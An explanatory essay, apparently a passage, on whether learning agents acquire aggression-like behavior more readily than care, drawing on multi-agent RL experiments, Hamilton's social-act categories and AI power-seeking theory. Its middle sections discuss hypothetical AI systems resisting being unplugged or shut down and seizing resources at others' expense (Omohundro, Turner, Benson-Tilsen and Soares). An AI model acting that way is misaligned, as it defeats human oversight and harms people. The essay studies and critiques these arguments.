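# Do learning agents acquire aggression-like behavior more readily than care-like behavior?

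## What is being compared: aggression, care and "more readily"

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Over the past decade, researchers have put several such agents into one simulated world and recorded what they learn to do to each other. Agents have learned to attack rivals in some of these worlds and to hunt together in others. The question here is whether such agents learn to harm more easily than they learn to help. Researchers in biology ask a related question, whether attack relies on more basic brain machinery than care does.

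Experiments can answer the question only once its terms are defined. "Aggression" and "care" can refer to feelings or to effects, and "more readily" has at least five meanings, which may lead to different answers.

### How an agent learns from reward

At each time step the agent observes part of its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent maximizes the expected value of

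r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set γ at 0.99 by default. At that value a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The discount matters for social behavior because the payoff from dealing with another agent often comes late.

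Leibo and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a network estimates, for each observation and possible action, how much discounted reward will follow. After each action, the estimate moves a little toward the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the new situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally takes a random one, since otherwise it would never find out what the alternatives are worth. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that an agent relying on chance to find rewards may wait extremely long for its first nonzero one, and until then it has little to learn from. Agents will therefore be late to learn an act that brings reward only after several well-timed steps, whether it harms or helps others.

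When several agents share a world, the simplest arrangement is to make each one an independent learner. It maximizes its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment, without reasoning about how they learn. Another agent's hunger or injury matters to the learner only when it changes the learner's own later reward. So an independent learner starts with no incentive to hurt or help others, and acquires either incentive from how the world links its reward to what happens to them.

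### What the reward function supplies

The reward function, the rule that turns events into reward, is in place before learning starts. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, ask where it comes from. An engineer writes it in artificial intelligence, while animals' motivation comes from evolution over many generations. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes evolution as slowly changing the internal reward function, while learning works fast, within one lifetime. If a rat finds contact with its pups rewarding, evolution probably supplied the liking, but the rat may still have to learn how to get the pups back into the nest.

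The parallel is loose. Hamidi and Deacon themselves doubt that a single number can represent an animal's goals, because many bodily needs work as limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximize. But their objection doesn't affect the distinction that matters here, between what an agent brings to learning and what it acquires through learning.

The same division can make two experiments that look alike very different. In Gathering, one of Leibo and colleagues' two games, agents collect apples and can knock a rival out for a while with a beam. The designers attached no reward to a hit, and agents that learned to fire did so because an absent rival leaves more apples. In the other game, Wolfpack, the designers rewarded both wolves whenever one caught the prey with its partner close by, and they could make that reward larger than the one for a lone capture. They therefore rewarded joint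 hunting directly, but not attack. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) goes further and gives an agent a point for each time step on which a copy of its own genotype is alive, plus an amount for every related genotype alive, in proportion to genetic similarity. If such agents protect their relatives, the designers have already rewarded them for their relatives' survival, and the agents only have to learn how to protect them.

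### Harm and help by their effects

Aggression-like behavior harms or removes another agent. Care-like behavior is action, such as feeding or rescuing, directed at another agent's need. Both definitions rely on effects rather than on feelings such as anger or tenderness, which no one can observe in a simulated agent.

Animal researchers have reached a similar position for their own reasons. d'Isa (2025), in *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research*, counts a voluntary act as prosocial if it benefits another individual, whatever the motive. A cleaner fish that eats parasites off a larger fish is feeding itself, but it also benefits the larger fish. Motives can be very hard to establish. In 1962 Rice and Gainer found that rats press a bar to lower another rat suspended in the air, and called this altruism. A year later Lavery and Foley showed that rats also press a bar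 to turn off recorded rat calls or white noise, so the rats in the first study may only have wanted the noise to stop. Under either explanation, pressing the bar lowers the suspended rat. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025), in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, likewise distinguish prosocial action from empathy, which is assessed in animals largely through subjective judgments about inner states.

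A good effect is not quite enough to make a behavior "directed at another agent's need". Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, do not call this cooperation, because the benefit to the beetles plays no part in why elephants produce dung. A practical check is to remove the need and see whether the behavior stops. Experimenters did this with rats that open a box to free a trapped companion. According to d'Isa, the rats opened the box much less often when it was empty or held an object.

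Most multi-agent experiments measure cooperation and defection in a social dilemma, rather than attack or care. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Defection is the selfish choice, and it usually involves no attack. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies several such games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch thins out and never regrow once the last one is gone. Defectors pick the last apple, which leaves everyone hungry but involves no attack. In Clean Up, a selfish agent leaves the work of cleaning a dirty river to others. In the two games of Leibo and colleagues, defection means shooting a rival in Gathering but hunting alone in Wolfpack. A finding that self-interested agents defect is therefore weak evidence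 that they attack.

Cooperation is just as far from care. In Gathering, a cooperator is an agent that seldom fires, and it can do that while ignoring its neighbor completely. Charron and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma for rats in which both animals get a food pellet if neither presses the lever, so cooperating means not pressing it. In *SocialJax*, a suite of nine social-dilemma environments, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) had to choose a separate measure of cooperation for each type of game, such as apples left on the map, river tiles cleaned or gold mined. In the harvest game, the cooperation score can stay high even when no agent eats. Some agents that they trained to favor others left so many apples unpicked that the group's total harvest fell, and in extreme cases agents picked none at all.

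### Hamilton's table of social acts

A better sorting scheme comes from the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton, who classified social acts by whether the actor gains or loses and whether the recipient gains or loses. He named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970. West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" for the remaining case, in which both gain, because biologists already used "cooperation" and "mutualism" for other things.

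| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: two agents hunt together and each gets more than it would alone | Selfishness: an agent tags a rival and eats the food the rival would have eaten |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism: an agent gives its own food to a helpless partner | Spite: an agent attacks at a loss and never recovers the cost |

Joint hunting fits Hamilton's classification least well, because he classified single acts and a joint hunt requires two acts. *The Limits of Our Explanation* uses "mutual benefit" only for outcomes in which both agents gain, which suits joint hunting better.

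Hamilton's gains and losses are changes in the number of surviving offspring over a lifetime. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* restates the four types so that they also cover rational decisions and learning. Both versions classify an act by its total effects, including later ones. A shot in Gathering is therefore selfish, because the shooter gains apples later. Its immediate effects alone would make it look spiteful, since it earns nothing at first and takes time away from picking apples.

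Biologists have made this mistake, according to Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. Earlier models had predicted that animals in small populations would hold territories larger than they need, purely to shut others out. Those models included the actor's cost of holding the extra land but left out the benefit to its own offspring, which then face less competition. When that benefit is included, holding the oversized territory is selfish, not spiteful. True spite must meet a much stricter condition. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors an act when −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B the effect on the recipient and R their relatedness. For spite, C is positive and B is negative, so R must be negative too, which means the actor must single out victims less related to it than the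 bystanders who benefit. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes spite as rare in animals, though surprisingly common in humans.

The unit used to measure costs and benefits can also change which cell an act belongs in. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) simulates parents that give food energy to their infants. This is altruistic if measured in the parent's energy, but benefits the parent if measured in copies of its genes. Similarly, a learning agent that receives half of its partner's reward on top of its own may lose food but gain reward by feeding the partner. Costs and benefits here are therefore measured in the agent's own material payoff, such as apples or energy, before designers add any share of another agent's payoff.

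### Profitable harm against costly help

When acts are measured by their effect on the agent's own payoff, part of the dispute can be settled without an experiment. An agent that maximizes its own payoff will, if training works at all, stop any act that lowers that payoff, whether the act is feeding a partner or attacking one. The claim that care "needs something extra" is therefore true of altruism by construction, and equally true of spite.

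The usual comparison is between tagging a rival and feeding a helpless partner, which differ both in whether the other agent suffers and in whether the actor profits. If agents learn the tagging and not the feeding, profit alone would explain it. In a task that Charron and colleagues describe, rats could choose between a lever that gave them food and shocked a neighbor and a lever that only gave them food. The rats moved away from the harmful lever, but they were less reluctant to use it when it gave three pellets and the other lever gave one, even though the shock was the same.

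A fair comparison stays within one row of the table, setting profitable harm against profitable help, or spite against altruism. For example, agents could either drive off a rival or hunt with it, and profit either way. Even within a row, the two acts can differ in other ways, such as when the reward arrives. In Wolfpack it comes at the moment of capture, while in Gathering it comes some time after the shot, so an agent that discounts future rewards steeply will favor joint hunting for reasons unrelated to help or harm. A clean test would offer both acts in one environment, with the same gain, the same delay and about the same difficulty.

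*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) documents a five-player game, Externality Mushrooms, that comes close to such a world for the bottom row. Eating a red mushroom gives the eater 1 point. A green one gives 2 points, split equally among all players. A blue one gives 3 points, split among everyone except the eater, so eating it helps others without a return. An orange one loses its eater 0.1 points and destroys each red mushroom with probability 0.25, so eating it does harm at a loss to the eater.

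Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on this game with a modified reward,

own reward × cos θ + average reward of the others × sin θ.

At θ = 0° only the agent's own reward counts, at 90° only the other agents' rewards count, and below 0° the others' gains count as losses. The five agents in each run had angles of −15°, 0°, 60°, 75° and 90°. Those with low or negative angles ate red mushrooms and even some orange ones, while those with high angles ate more green and blue ones.

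The experiment does not show that spite requires a smaller shift from self-interest than care does, although the spiteful agent was set at −15° and the caring one at 60°. No agent was tested between 0° and 60°, and simple arithmetic puts the switch to blue mushrooms in that gap. In immediate payoffs, a blue mushroom is worth 0.75 × sin θ to its eater and a red one cos θ, so blue overtakes red when tan θ exceeds 4/3, at about 53°. That angle depends on the designers' choice of 3 points for blue; with 12 points it would be about 18°. The two acts also affect the eater differently. Eating an orange mushroom directly lowers the eater's reward and destroys food it might have wanted, while eating a blue one only takes time to digest. The game does show that one learning method can produce both acts once the reward includes an incentive for them.

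### Five measures of readiness

Suppose the acts do match. "More readily" can still mean any of the following.

1. Fewer training steps before the behavior appears. Leibo and colleagues trained their Gathering agents for 40 million steps, Willis and colleagues theirs for 18 million at each stage of a longer program. Such counts mean little across games or algorithms, and they are useful mainly when both behaviors are available in the same run.

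2. A larger share of runs in which it appears. Training starts from random network weights, so one set-up can end in different places. Madhushani and colleagues averaged over three runs, Willis and colleagues over five, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues ran 20 per setting. The number matters a good deal: a behavior that turns up in one run out of three will be absent from all of three runs about 30 percent of the time.

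3. A smaller network that suffices to learn it. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes. The larger one produced more attack in Gathering and less lone hunting in Wolfpack. They explain both results by difficulty, since aiming at a rival and coordinating with a partner each demand more than ignoring the other agent.

4. A wider range of environments that produce it. This depends on which environments the researcher decided to try. A sweep made up mostly of worlds with little food will make attack look widespread.

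5. Less that designers must add to the agent's own reward. Willis and colleagues let each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others, then looked for the largest s at which the group still did as well as it could. For Commons Harvest the answer lay between 0.29 and 0.33. At 0.29, with seven players, another agent's apple counts for about 0.4 of one's own.

The reward measure looks the most exact of the five, but it is sensitive to the threshold chosen for success. Guo and colleagues applied a similar method and reported that their open version of the harvest game needs fully shared reward, where another's apple counts for as much as one's own. Their threshold was 95 percent of the best return, and agents that valued another's apple at 0.75 of their own reached 94 percent. Both studies also measure only how much concern for others agents need before they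 cooperate, not how much ill will they need before they attack even when doing so lowers their own reward.

The measures can disagree within a single experiment. In the mushroom game, Willis and colleagues found that even purely self-interested agents do better in the long run with green mushrooms than with red, because eating green makes more green grow, and everyone is rewarded when the others later eat it. Neither color needs any added reward, so the two tie on the reward measure. But red was clearly easier to train, since agents that began training in the full group ate almost nothing else, and only those that started alone and gained companions one at a time learned to value green.

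That case compares a private gain with a shared one, but the same disagreement between measures can arise for harm and care. Consider a hypothetical version of Gathering with a button that takes one apple from the agent who presses it and gives three to a partner too weak to forage. An agent can learn to tag rivals from the reward for its own apples alone, but pressing the button is worthwhile only if each of the partner's apples counts for more than a third as much as one of its own. Tagging is therefore the readier behavior by added reward. However, pressing the button takes no aim, unlike tagging a moving rival. Once the partner's apples count enough, a network too small to learn to tag could still learn to give, in which case care comes first by network size.

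## Three answers and the arguments for them

Few researchers have asked directly whether learning agents take to harm more readily than to help. Several have argued for an answer while working on something else, such as the dangers of advanced AI or the origins of friendship in animals. Their answers fall into three groups. The aggression-first view holds that harming others comes readily to almost any agent, while care needs something extra. The dependence view holds that agents that need each other come to look after each other. The circumstances view holds that neither behavior is more readily acquired in general, and that the outcome depends on scarcity, the available actions and how hard each skill is to learn.

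### Why almost any goal might lead to harm

The best-known argument for the aggression-first view comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) he illustrated the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It goes roughly like this:

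1. The robot takes whatever actions lead to the most wins.
2. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing anyone from unplugging it serves the goal.
3. More computing power would win more games, and so would money for chess books and tutors. Acquiring both therefore serves the goal too.
4. Other agents hold some of these resources, or might reach them first, or might keep trying to unplug the robot.
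5. Nothing in the goal counts against hurting those agents, so the robot will hurt them whenever that leads to more wins.

The argument hardly depends on chess. Its steps also hold for goals such as curing a disease or counting sand grains, which is why Omohundro expected the drives in systems of any design. He thought their net effect would probably be quite negative unless designers put prosocial terms into the goal. Without such terms, he wrote, the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

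Later authors tried to prove parts of this. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showed that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal under most reward functions. The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can go left to a single state that it can never leave, or right to a room where it can settle in either of two states. If left is the better choice, swapping the left-hand state's reward with that of one of the two right-hand states makes right better. So every assignment of rewards that makes left better has a counterpart that makes right better, and some assignments make right better both before and after the swap. If the three rewards are independent random draws and only the long run matters, right is better two times out of three.

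Turner and colleagues define an agent's power at a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the discounted reward that the best policy would collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot control where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. When each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

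Designers often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions favor avoiding it. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where a ghost's touch ends the game. Most possible reward functions over the game's states favor staying alive, although hardly any resemble the game's real score.

None of this yet involves harm to anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will also gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking takes power away from others.

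*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) comes closest to a proof of harm. It models a universe of separate regions, where an agent moves resources between regions to bring about final states that it values. The agent may be indifferent to a region, meaning that nothing that happens there affects its score. The paper proves that if actions in such a region yield more resources than they use, and the surplus allows a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without it, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the agent could lose, by its own values, in the region itself.

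They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. The agent's score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. It can burn a cell, which ruins the cell for good and yields a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If people live in a region with zero weight, the agent burns all of its cells, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. If their region has some weight, the agent may still burn its 1s to create 1s in a region with more weight. If their region has a lot of weight, the agent fills it with 1s, whatever the inhabitants would have preferred. An agent can therefore value some state of a region without caring for the people in it.

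### Is kindness an accident of history?

The chess robot argument is about harm, but Nate Soares, the second author of that model, has also argued that kindness does not arise easily. *Niceness is unnatural* (Soares, 2022) responds to people who hope that AI systems trained among other agents will pick up compassion much as humans did. Those people have some evidence that real concern for others is an advantage. Humans are good at spotting cheats and people who only pretend to care, and sociopaths have not taken over the population.

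Soares's first reply was that kindness spread among our ancestors because it led to more children, presumably by making alliances and trust easier. Other traits could have had the same effect, including a record of honesty, a mind that others can easily read, or merger with one's allies. Even minds that do adopt each other's goals have to settle many details, such as how much of the other's goals to adopt, how long to stay patient, and which kinds of cheating to punish. Human evolution settled these in one way, and a mind that settled them differently might not look nice to us at all.

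Soares's third reply is that humans may feel empathy because they understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so imagining someone else's pain could easily set off their own. An AI system with a different internal design might not have this overlap. Finally, he expects a system that examines its own motives to be able to discard kindness. It might notice that its concern covers only people in front of its camera, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping the concern instead of widening it.

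If Soares is right on all four points, human-style kindness is unlikely to appear in a trained agent by luck. But human jealousy, hatred and vengefulness are also highly detailed and depend on how our ancestors lived, so they would be unlikely to appear for the same reason. The argument therefore gives reason to expect an agent that is indifferent to others, but not a hostile one. His substitutes for kindness are also fairly benign. An agent that keeps its promises only to protect its reputation would count as a cooperator in most of the experiments that measure behavior by its effects.

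Readers raised other objections in the replies to *Niceness is unnatural*. One proposed "Niceness is contingent" as a better title because niceness occurs often and reliably in nature. Another pointed out that designers need not rerun human evolution to get its results, since they could find out how social instincts work in people and build something similar directly. Both objections seem right, but they do little to weaken the aggression-first view, which is only that care needs something extra and doesn't rule out adding it.

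Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of the study of animal behavior, made an evolutionary argument for the view in *On Aggression* (1963). He claimed that aggression between members of the same species is millions of years older than friendship and love. He argued that nearly all living reptiles are aggressive and that ancient ones were probably no less so, whereas personal bonds occur only in certain bony fish, birds and mammals. He concluded that aggression can exist without love, but thought the reverse never happens. When a greylag gander drives off an outsider and returns to his mate, the pair perform a loud "triumph ceremony". Lorenz interpreted this as an attack that evolution had redirected past the partner and turned into a bond.

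Even if Lorenz was right that fighting is older than personal bonds, care doesn't require a personal bond. Such a bond is attachment to a particular individual, and many animals feed or guard their young without one, as burying beetles do when they feed their larvae. This counts as care-like behavior under the definition used here, and Lorenz's argument doesn't show that it is younger than fighting. An older behavior is also not necessarily easier to learn. Evolutionary age may affect what an animal is born with, but a simulated agent that starts from random network weights inherits no evolved behavior.

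### What indifference does and does not predict

The chess robot argument has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. An agent indifferent to others will harm or help them, depending on which serves its goals. Omohundro lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as the ways a system might obtain what others own, and trade normally leaves both sides better off.

The agent's attitude has little effect on whether it helps or attacks a neighbor, as a made-up example shows. Say the neighbor eats four apples a day that the agent could have eaten, but also scares away birds that would take six. By removing the neighbor, the agent would lose two apples a day. If the neighbor were starving, the agent would gain by feeding it, as long as this took fewer than two apples a day. Now let the birds take only three. Removing the neighbor then brings in one extra apple a day, and the agent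 attacks if that takes little enough effort. Its behavior changes because the birds take fewer apples, though it is as indifferent to the neighbor as before.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept the point. Their model predicts that agents will trade and cooperate as long as this yields more than force does. Their theorems prove only that the agent takes some resource-producing action in the region, which could be buying from the inhabitants. The regions also contain no other agent that learns or plans. To argue for aggression, Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a sufficiently powerful agent will often gain more by force than by trade. That may well be true, but it depends on a difference in power and gives no reason to expect agents of similar strength to attack each other.

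The aggression-first view therefore needs a further premise, that harming others is rewarded more often than helping them across the worlds in which agents learn. One reason to think so is that agents that need the same food or space are rivals whether or not they have anything to offer each other. Another is that an agent that permanently removes a rival doesn't have to deal with it again, while an agent that helps a hungry partner has to feed it every day. Simulations by Edouard Harris and a colleague also give the premise some support. Harris reports in *Summary of the sequence* that agents whose final goals did not compete still tended, on average, to become competitive in how they valued the intermediate states that helped them reach those goals. This held in the settings they tried, and it concerns how the agents valued states, not whether they attacked.

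Other results count against the premise. The theorem by Turner and colleagues suggests that an optimal agent moving through a room will tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves the agent with fewer options. Destroying another agent would likewise tend to reduce its options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

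Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions can predict behavior at all. Thorstad's thought experiment replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same count most reward functions should favor going there. But a sensible agent seems more likely to treat all of Dreamland as another way of being switched off. If so, the number of states is not a good guide to what agents value.

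Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Working with decision trees and arbitrary goals, Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But often we can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, and in those cases we can't use the claim to predict what it will do. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This is consistent with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument about force and trade, but it applies poorly to a world of several evenly matched learners.

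Thorstad also objects that agents do not always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. On the aggression-first view, someone with such values would indeed hold back, but designers have to put those values into an agent. An agent rewarded only for apples has none, so the objection counts against this view only for agents that acquire concern for others in some other way, as language models might from human writing.

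The view's best argument may be about accidental harm. Living things need a narrow range of conditions, and most large changes to their surroundings take them outside it. An agent that rearranges the world for its own purposes will therefore harm bystanders more often than it helps them, even without hostility or rivalry. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about the human-occupied region, whose inhabitants have complicated preferences that an indifferent agent is unlikely to satisfy by chance. This asymmetry between harm and help is real, but it applies to side effects and doesn't settle whether agents learn to target each other more readily than they learn to feed each other.

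### Care that grows out of dependence

The dependence view starts from almost the same premise, that it is useful to keep options open, but reaches a quite different conclusion. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) state it most fully for artificial agents in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They consider agents whose sensors, limbs and policy are all parts of the world and can therefore break. Such an agent is vulnerable if damage brings it closer to a state from which it can never act again. It is mortal if such states exist and no one resets the simulation after it reaches one. A typical simulated agent is not mortal in this sense, because it begins another episode.

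To persist for long in an unpredictable world, they argue, an agent should keep as much control as possible over its future. They measure this by empowerment, the agent's ability to influence which future states come about. The usual formula is

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's sequence of actions, S is the state some steps later, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much one can infer about either from the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. In a fully predictable world this comes to the logarithm of the number of different states that the agent can bring about. If it can bring about eight, its empowerment is three bits. A dead agent can bring about only one, so its empowerment is zero. Unlike the power that Turner and colleagues define, empowerment involves no rewards at all.

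Other agents can enlarge or shrink the set of futures that an agent can reach. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that interdependent agents can reach more futures by pooling resources and information than any of them could alone. An agent therefore benefits from protecting or restoring a partner's capacity to act.

Two hypothetical robots illustrate the argument. Each has a 10 percent chance of breaking down on any given day. Neither can repair itself, but a working robot can repair a broken one the same evening. A robot alone has about a 4 percent chance of still working after 30 days. If the robots repair each other, they are lost only when both break down on the same day, which has a 1 percent chance of happening on any given day. The pair then has about a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 days, so even a robot with no concern for its partner should repair it.

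Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge, however, that agents may restrict each other when one agent's gain in options is another's loss. They call this "frequently maladaptive" in open-ended worlds, where it leaves everyone more exposed to later shocks. How frequently depends on how often agents are partners and how often they are rivals, which they do not estimate. The aggression-first view leaves the same question open.

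Preserving an agent's options also differs from meeting its needs. According to Turner and colleagues, earlier researchers found that an agent designed to minimize a human player's empowerment acted as an adversary, while agents that maximized it were helpful. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) uses Turner and colleagues' theorem to justify helping others by widening their choices. If most goals are easier to reach with more options, a helper can be useful without knowing what the other agent wants. When someone proposed human empowerment as a goal for AI in the discussion of *Niceness is unnatural*, critics objected that the easiest way to increase people's abilities might be to change them drastically, including what they care about. All of these helpers aim to increase someone else's options, whereas the agents that Christov-Moore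 and colleagues describe maximize their own options and protect others only as a means to that end.

### When the partner stops being useful

Suppose that one of the two robots permanently loses its repair arm. It will still break down, but it can no longer fix its partner. If the partner made repairs only to keep itself running, it now has no reason to continue, and if spare parts are short, it has a reason to take the damaged robot apart. Its earlier repairs did help, and an observer who recorded only their effects would have called them care, but they depended on the damaged robot's usefulness rather than its need.

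The robot might still help a partner that is no longer useful. If it cannot tell whether the partner will recover, another repair is a reasonable bet. A policy trained only with useful partners may also keep repairing useless ones out of habit, because it never learned to tell them apart. Neither source of help is very secure. Repair becomes a worse bet as evidence builds up that the partner will not recover, and further training would remove the habit, since repairs now use resources without bringing any benefit.

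Christov-Moore and colleagues propose something more durable, in which an embodied agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It learns to treat whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as an extension of itself, and that may include other agents. They describe a "slippery slope" from coordination to concern. But a sick or injured partner is harder to predict and coordinate with than a healthy one. If reliability determines which others an agent treats as part of itself, it is most likely to exclude those who most need help. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment in which agents could see a partner's bodily state but did not care for the partner until the designers made the partner's need part of the agents' own, a design known as homeostatic coupling.

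Animals have long dealt with useless partners in the form of infants, which take food, warmth and protection and may never repay any of it. In *Love and Hate* (1970), Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt argued that friendly bonds come from this parental care, not from redirected attack as his teacher Lorenz thought. He pointed out that adults in many species court and calm each other with the gestures that parents use on their young. Courting birds feed each other as if feeding chicks, and he traced human kissing to mothers passing chewed food to their babies. As a contrast, he cited the marine iguana of the Galápagos, which does not look after its hatchlings. Adults lie packed together on the rocks but do not groom or feed each other.

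The primatologist Frans de Waal made a similar case for empathy. In *The Age of Empathy* (2009), he argued that it probably began with parental care, since mammal mothers who responded to their young's distress left more descendants than mothers who did not. Once animals respond to distress in their own young, similar signals from others can set off the same response. De Waal also argued, in *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (2008), that a motive can differ from the benefit that made it evolve. Animals mate without thinking of offspring, and similarly, a chimpanzee that comforts the loser of a fight need not expect anything in return.

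So animals, at least, can keep helping after it stops being useful, because evolution has made other individuals' distress matter to them directly. That answers the question about the robots, but it also concedes much of the aggression-first view, because a rat mother's inherited liking for her pups is "something extra". The two views then differ mostly over how special this extra is. Soares describes human kindness as the product of an unusual history. Parental care, though, evolved separately in insects, fish, frogs and mammals, so at least the simpler forms of care do not seem to need a rare accident. But it evolved under selection for surviving offspring, and most simulated agents train under no similar pressure.

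### Neither has general priority

The circumstances view comes from research on sequential social dilemmas, which play out over many steps. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player picks "cooperate" or "defect", and both moves are equally easy to make. Leibo and colleagues objected that in real conflicts people have to learn how to cooperate or defect while they are also learning whether to. They trained policies for two games, pairing peaceful policies with aggressive ones in Gathering and pack hunters with lone hunters in Wolfpack, and averaged the rewards into a payoff table for each game. Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but the selfish policy was the harder one to learn in Gathering and the easier one in Wolfpack.

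If that is right, which behavior agents learn more readily depends on their environment. One factor is scarcity. When apples regrow faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing from a rival's absence, so the chess robot argument does not apply.

The list of available actions matters at least as much, though it gets less attention. Agents in both games could move in four directions, turn left or right, fire a beam or stand still. None of these eight actions gives an apple to another agent. Gathering can therefore test whether agents learn to attack, but agents can't learn to feed each other in it. A game with no beam and a way to give food away would have the opposite bias. Neither experiment would show whether learning agents in general acquire aggression more readily than care.

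Defenders of the other two views can accept all this and still disagree, because one behavior may come first in more worlds than the other. Those on the aggression-first side can argue that food and space are nearly always limited, while those on the dependence side can argue that very few animals or machines can manage entirely alone. Two games are too few to show how often each behavior comes first, and these two compare defection with cooperation rather than attack with care.

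### Four questions that divide the views

The three views disagree in ways that evidence can address, on four questions.

1. Which brain system is more basic? If Lorenz was right, mammals should have old and self-sufficient circuits for attack, with attachment depending on them or arriving later. Eibl-Eibesfeldt and de Waal would expect care to have inherited circuits of its own, which came to respond to more individuals than the animal's young. Researchers can test this by switching each system on or off and observing whether the other still works. The circumstances view has little at stake in the result, since it concerns what agents learn and not what they are born with.

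2. Which behavior does trial and error reach first? The aggression-first view predicts that self-interested learners will find attack in most worlds where others compete with them, and will find help much less often. The circumstances view predicts that the order will reverse when experimenters change the food supply or make one skill harder. On the dependence view, the order should follow how much the agents need each other.

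3. Does care need a built-in stake in others? Everyone can agree that agents learn to help partners who repay them. The disputed case is a partner that never will. If agents without any added concern go on feeding such a partner, even after enough training to unlearn a habit, then the aggression-first view is wrong about the "something extra". If they stop, the dependence view has to rely on a stake supplied by evolution or by a designer.

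4. What do language models inherit from human text? A language model first learns to predict human writing, which is full of both cruelty and kindness, so it does not start out as indifferent as the chess robot. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Soares's argument suggests a less comforting reading, since a system can produce kind behavior in training without having kindness among its own goals. The refusal also cost the model nothing. It is harder to predict what such a model does when it can act, and when harming another agent would help it finish its task.

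## Is aggression more basic than care in the mammalian brain?

Lorenz's account implies that care depends on aggression. Neuroscientists can test this by switching small groups of brain cells on or off in an animal and watching how it treats others. Nearly all of this work is on mice and rats.

### Panksepp's seven systems

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp compiled the best-known list of inherited emotion circuits. In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans* (2011), he names seven primary emotional systems: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. He capitalizes the names to show that each refers to a network below the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and not to everything the ordinary word covers. SEEKING drives an animal to explore for food and other resources, and PANIC/GRIEF produces the distress of a young animal that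 has lost its mother.

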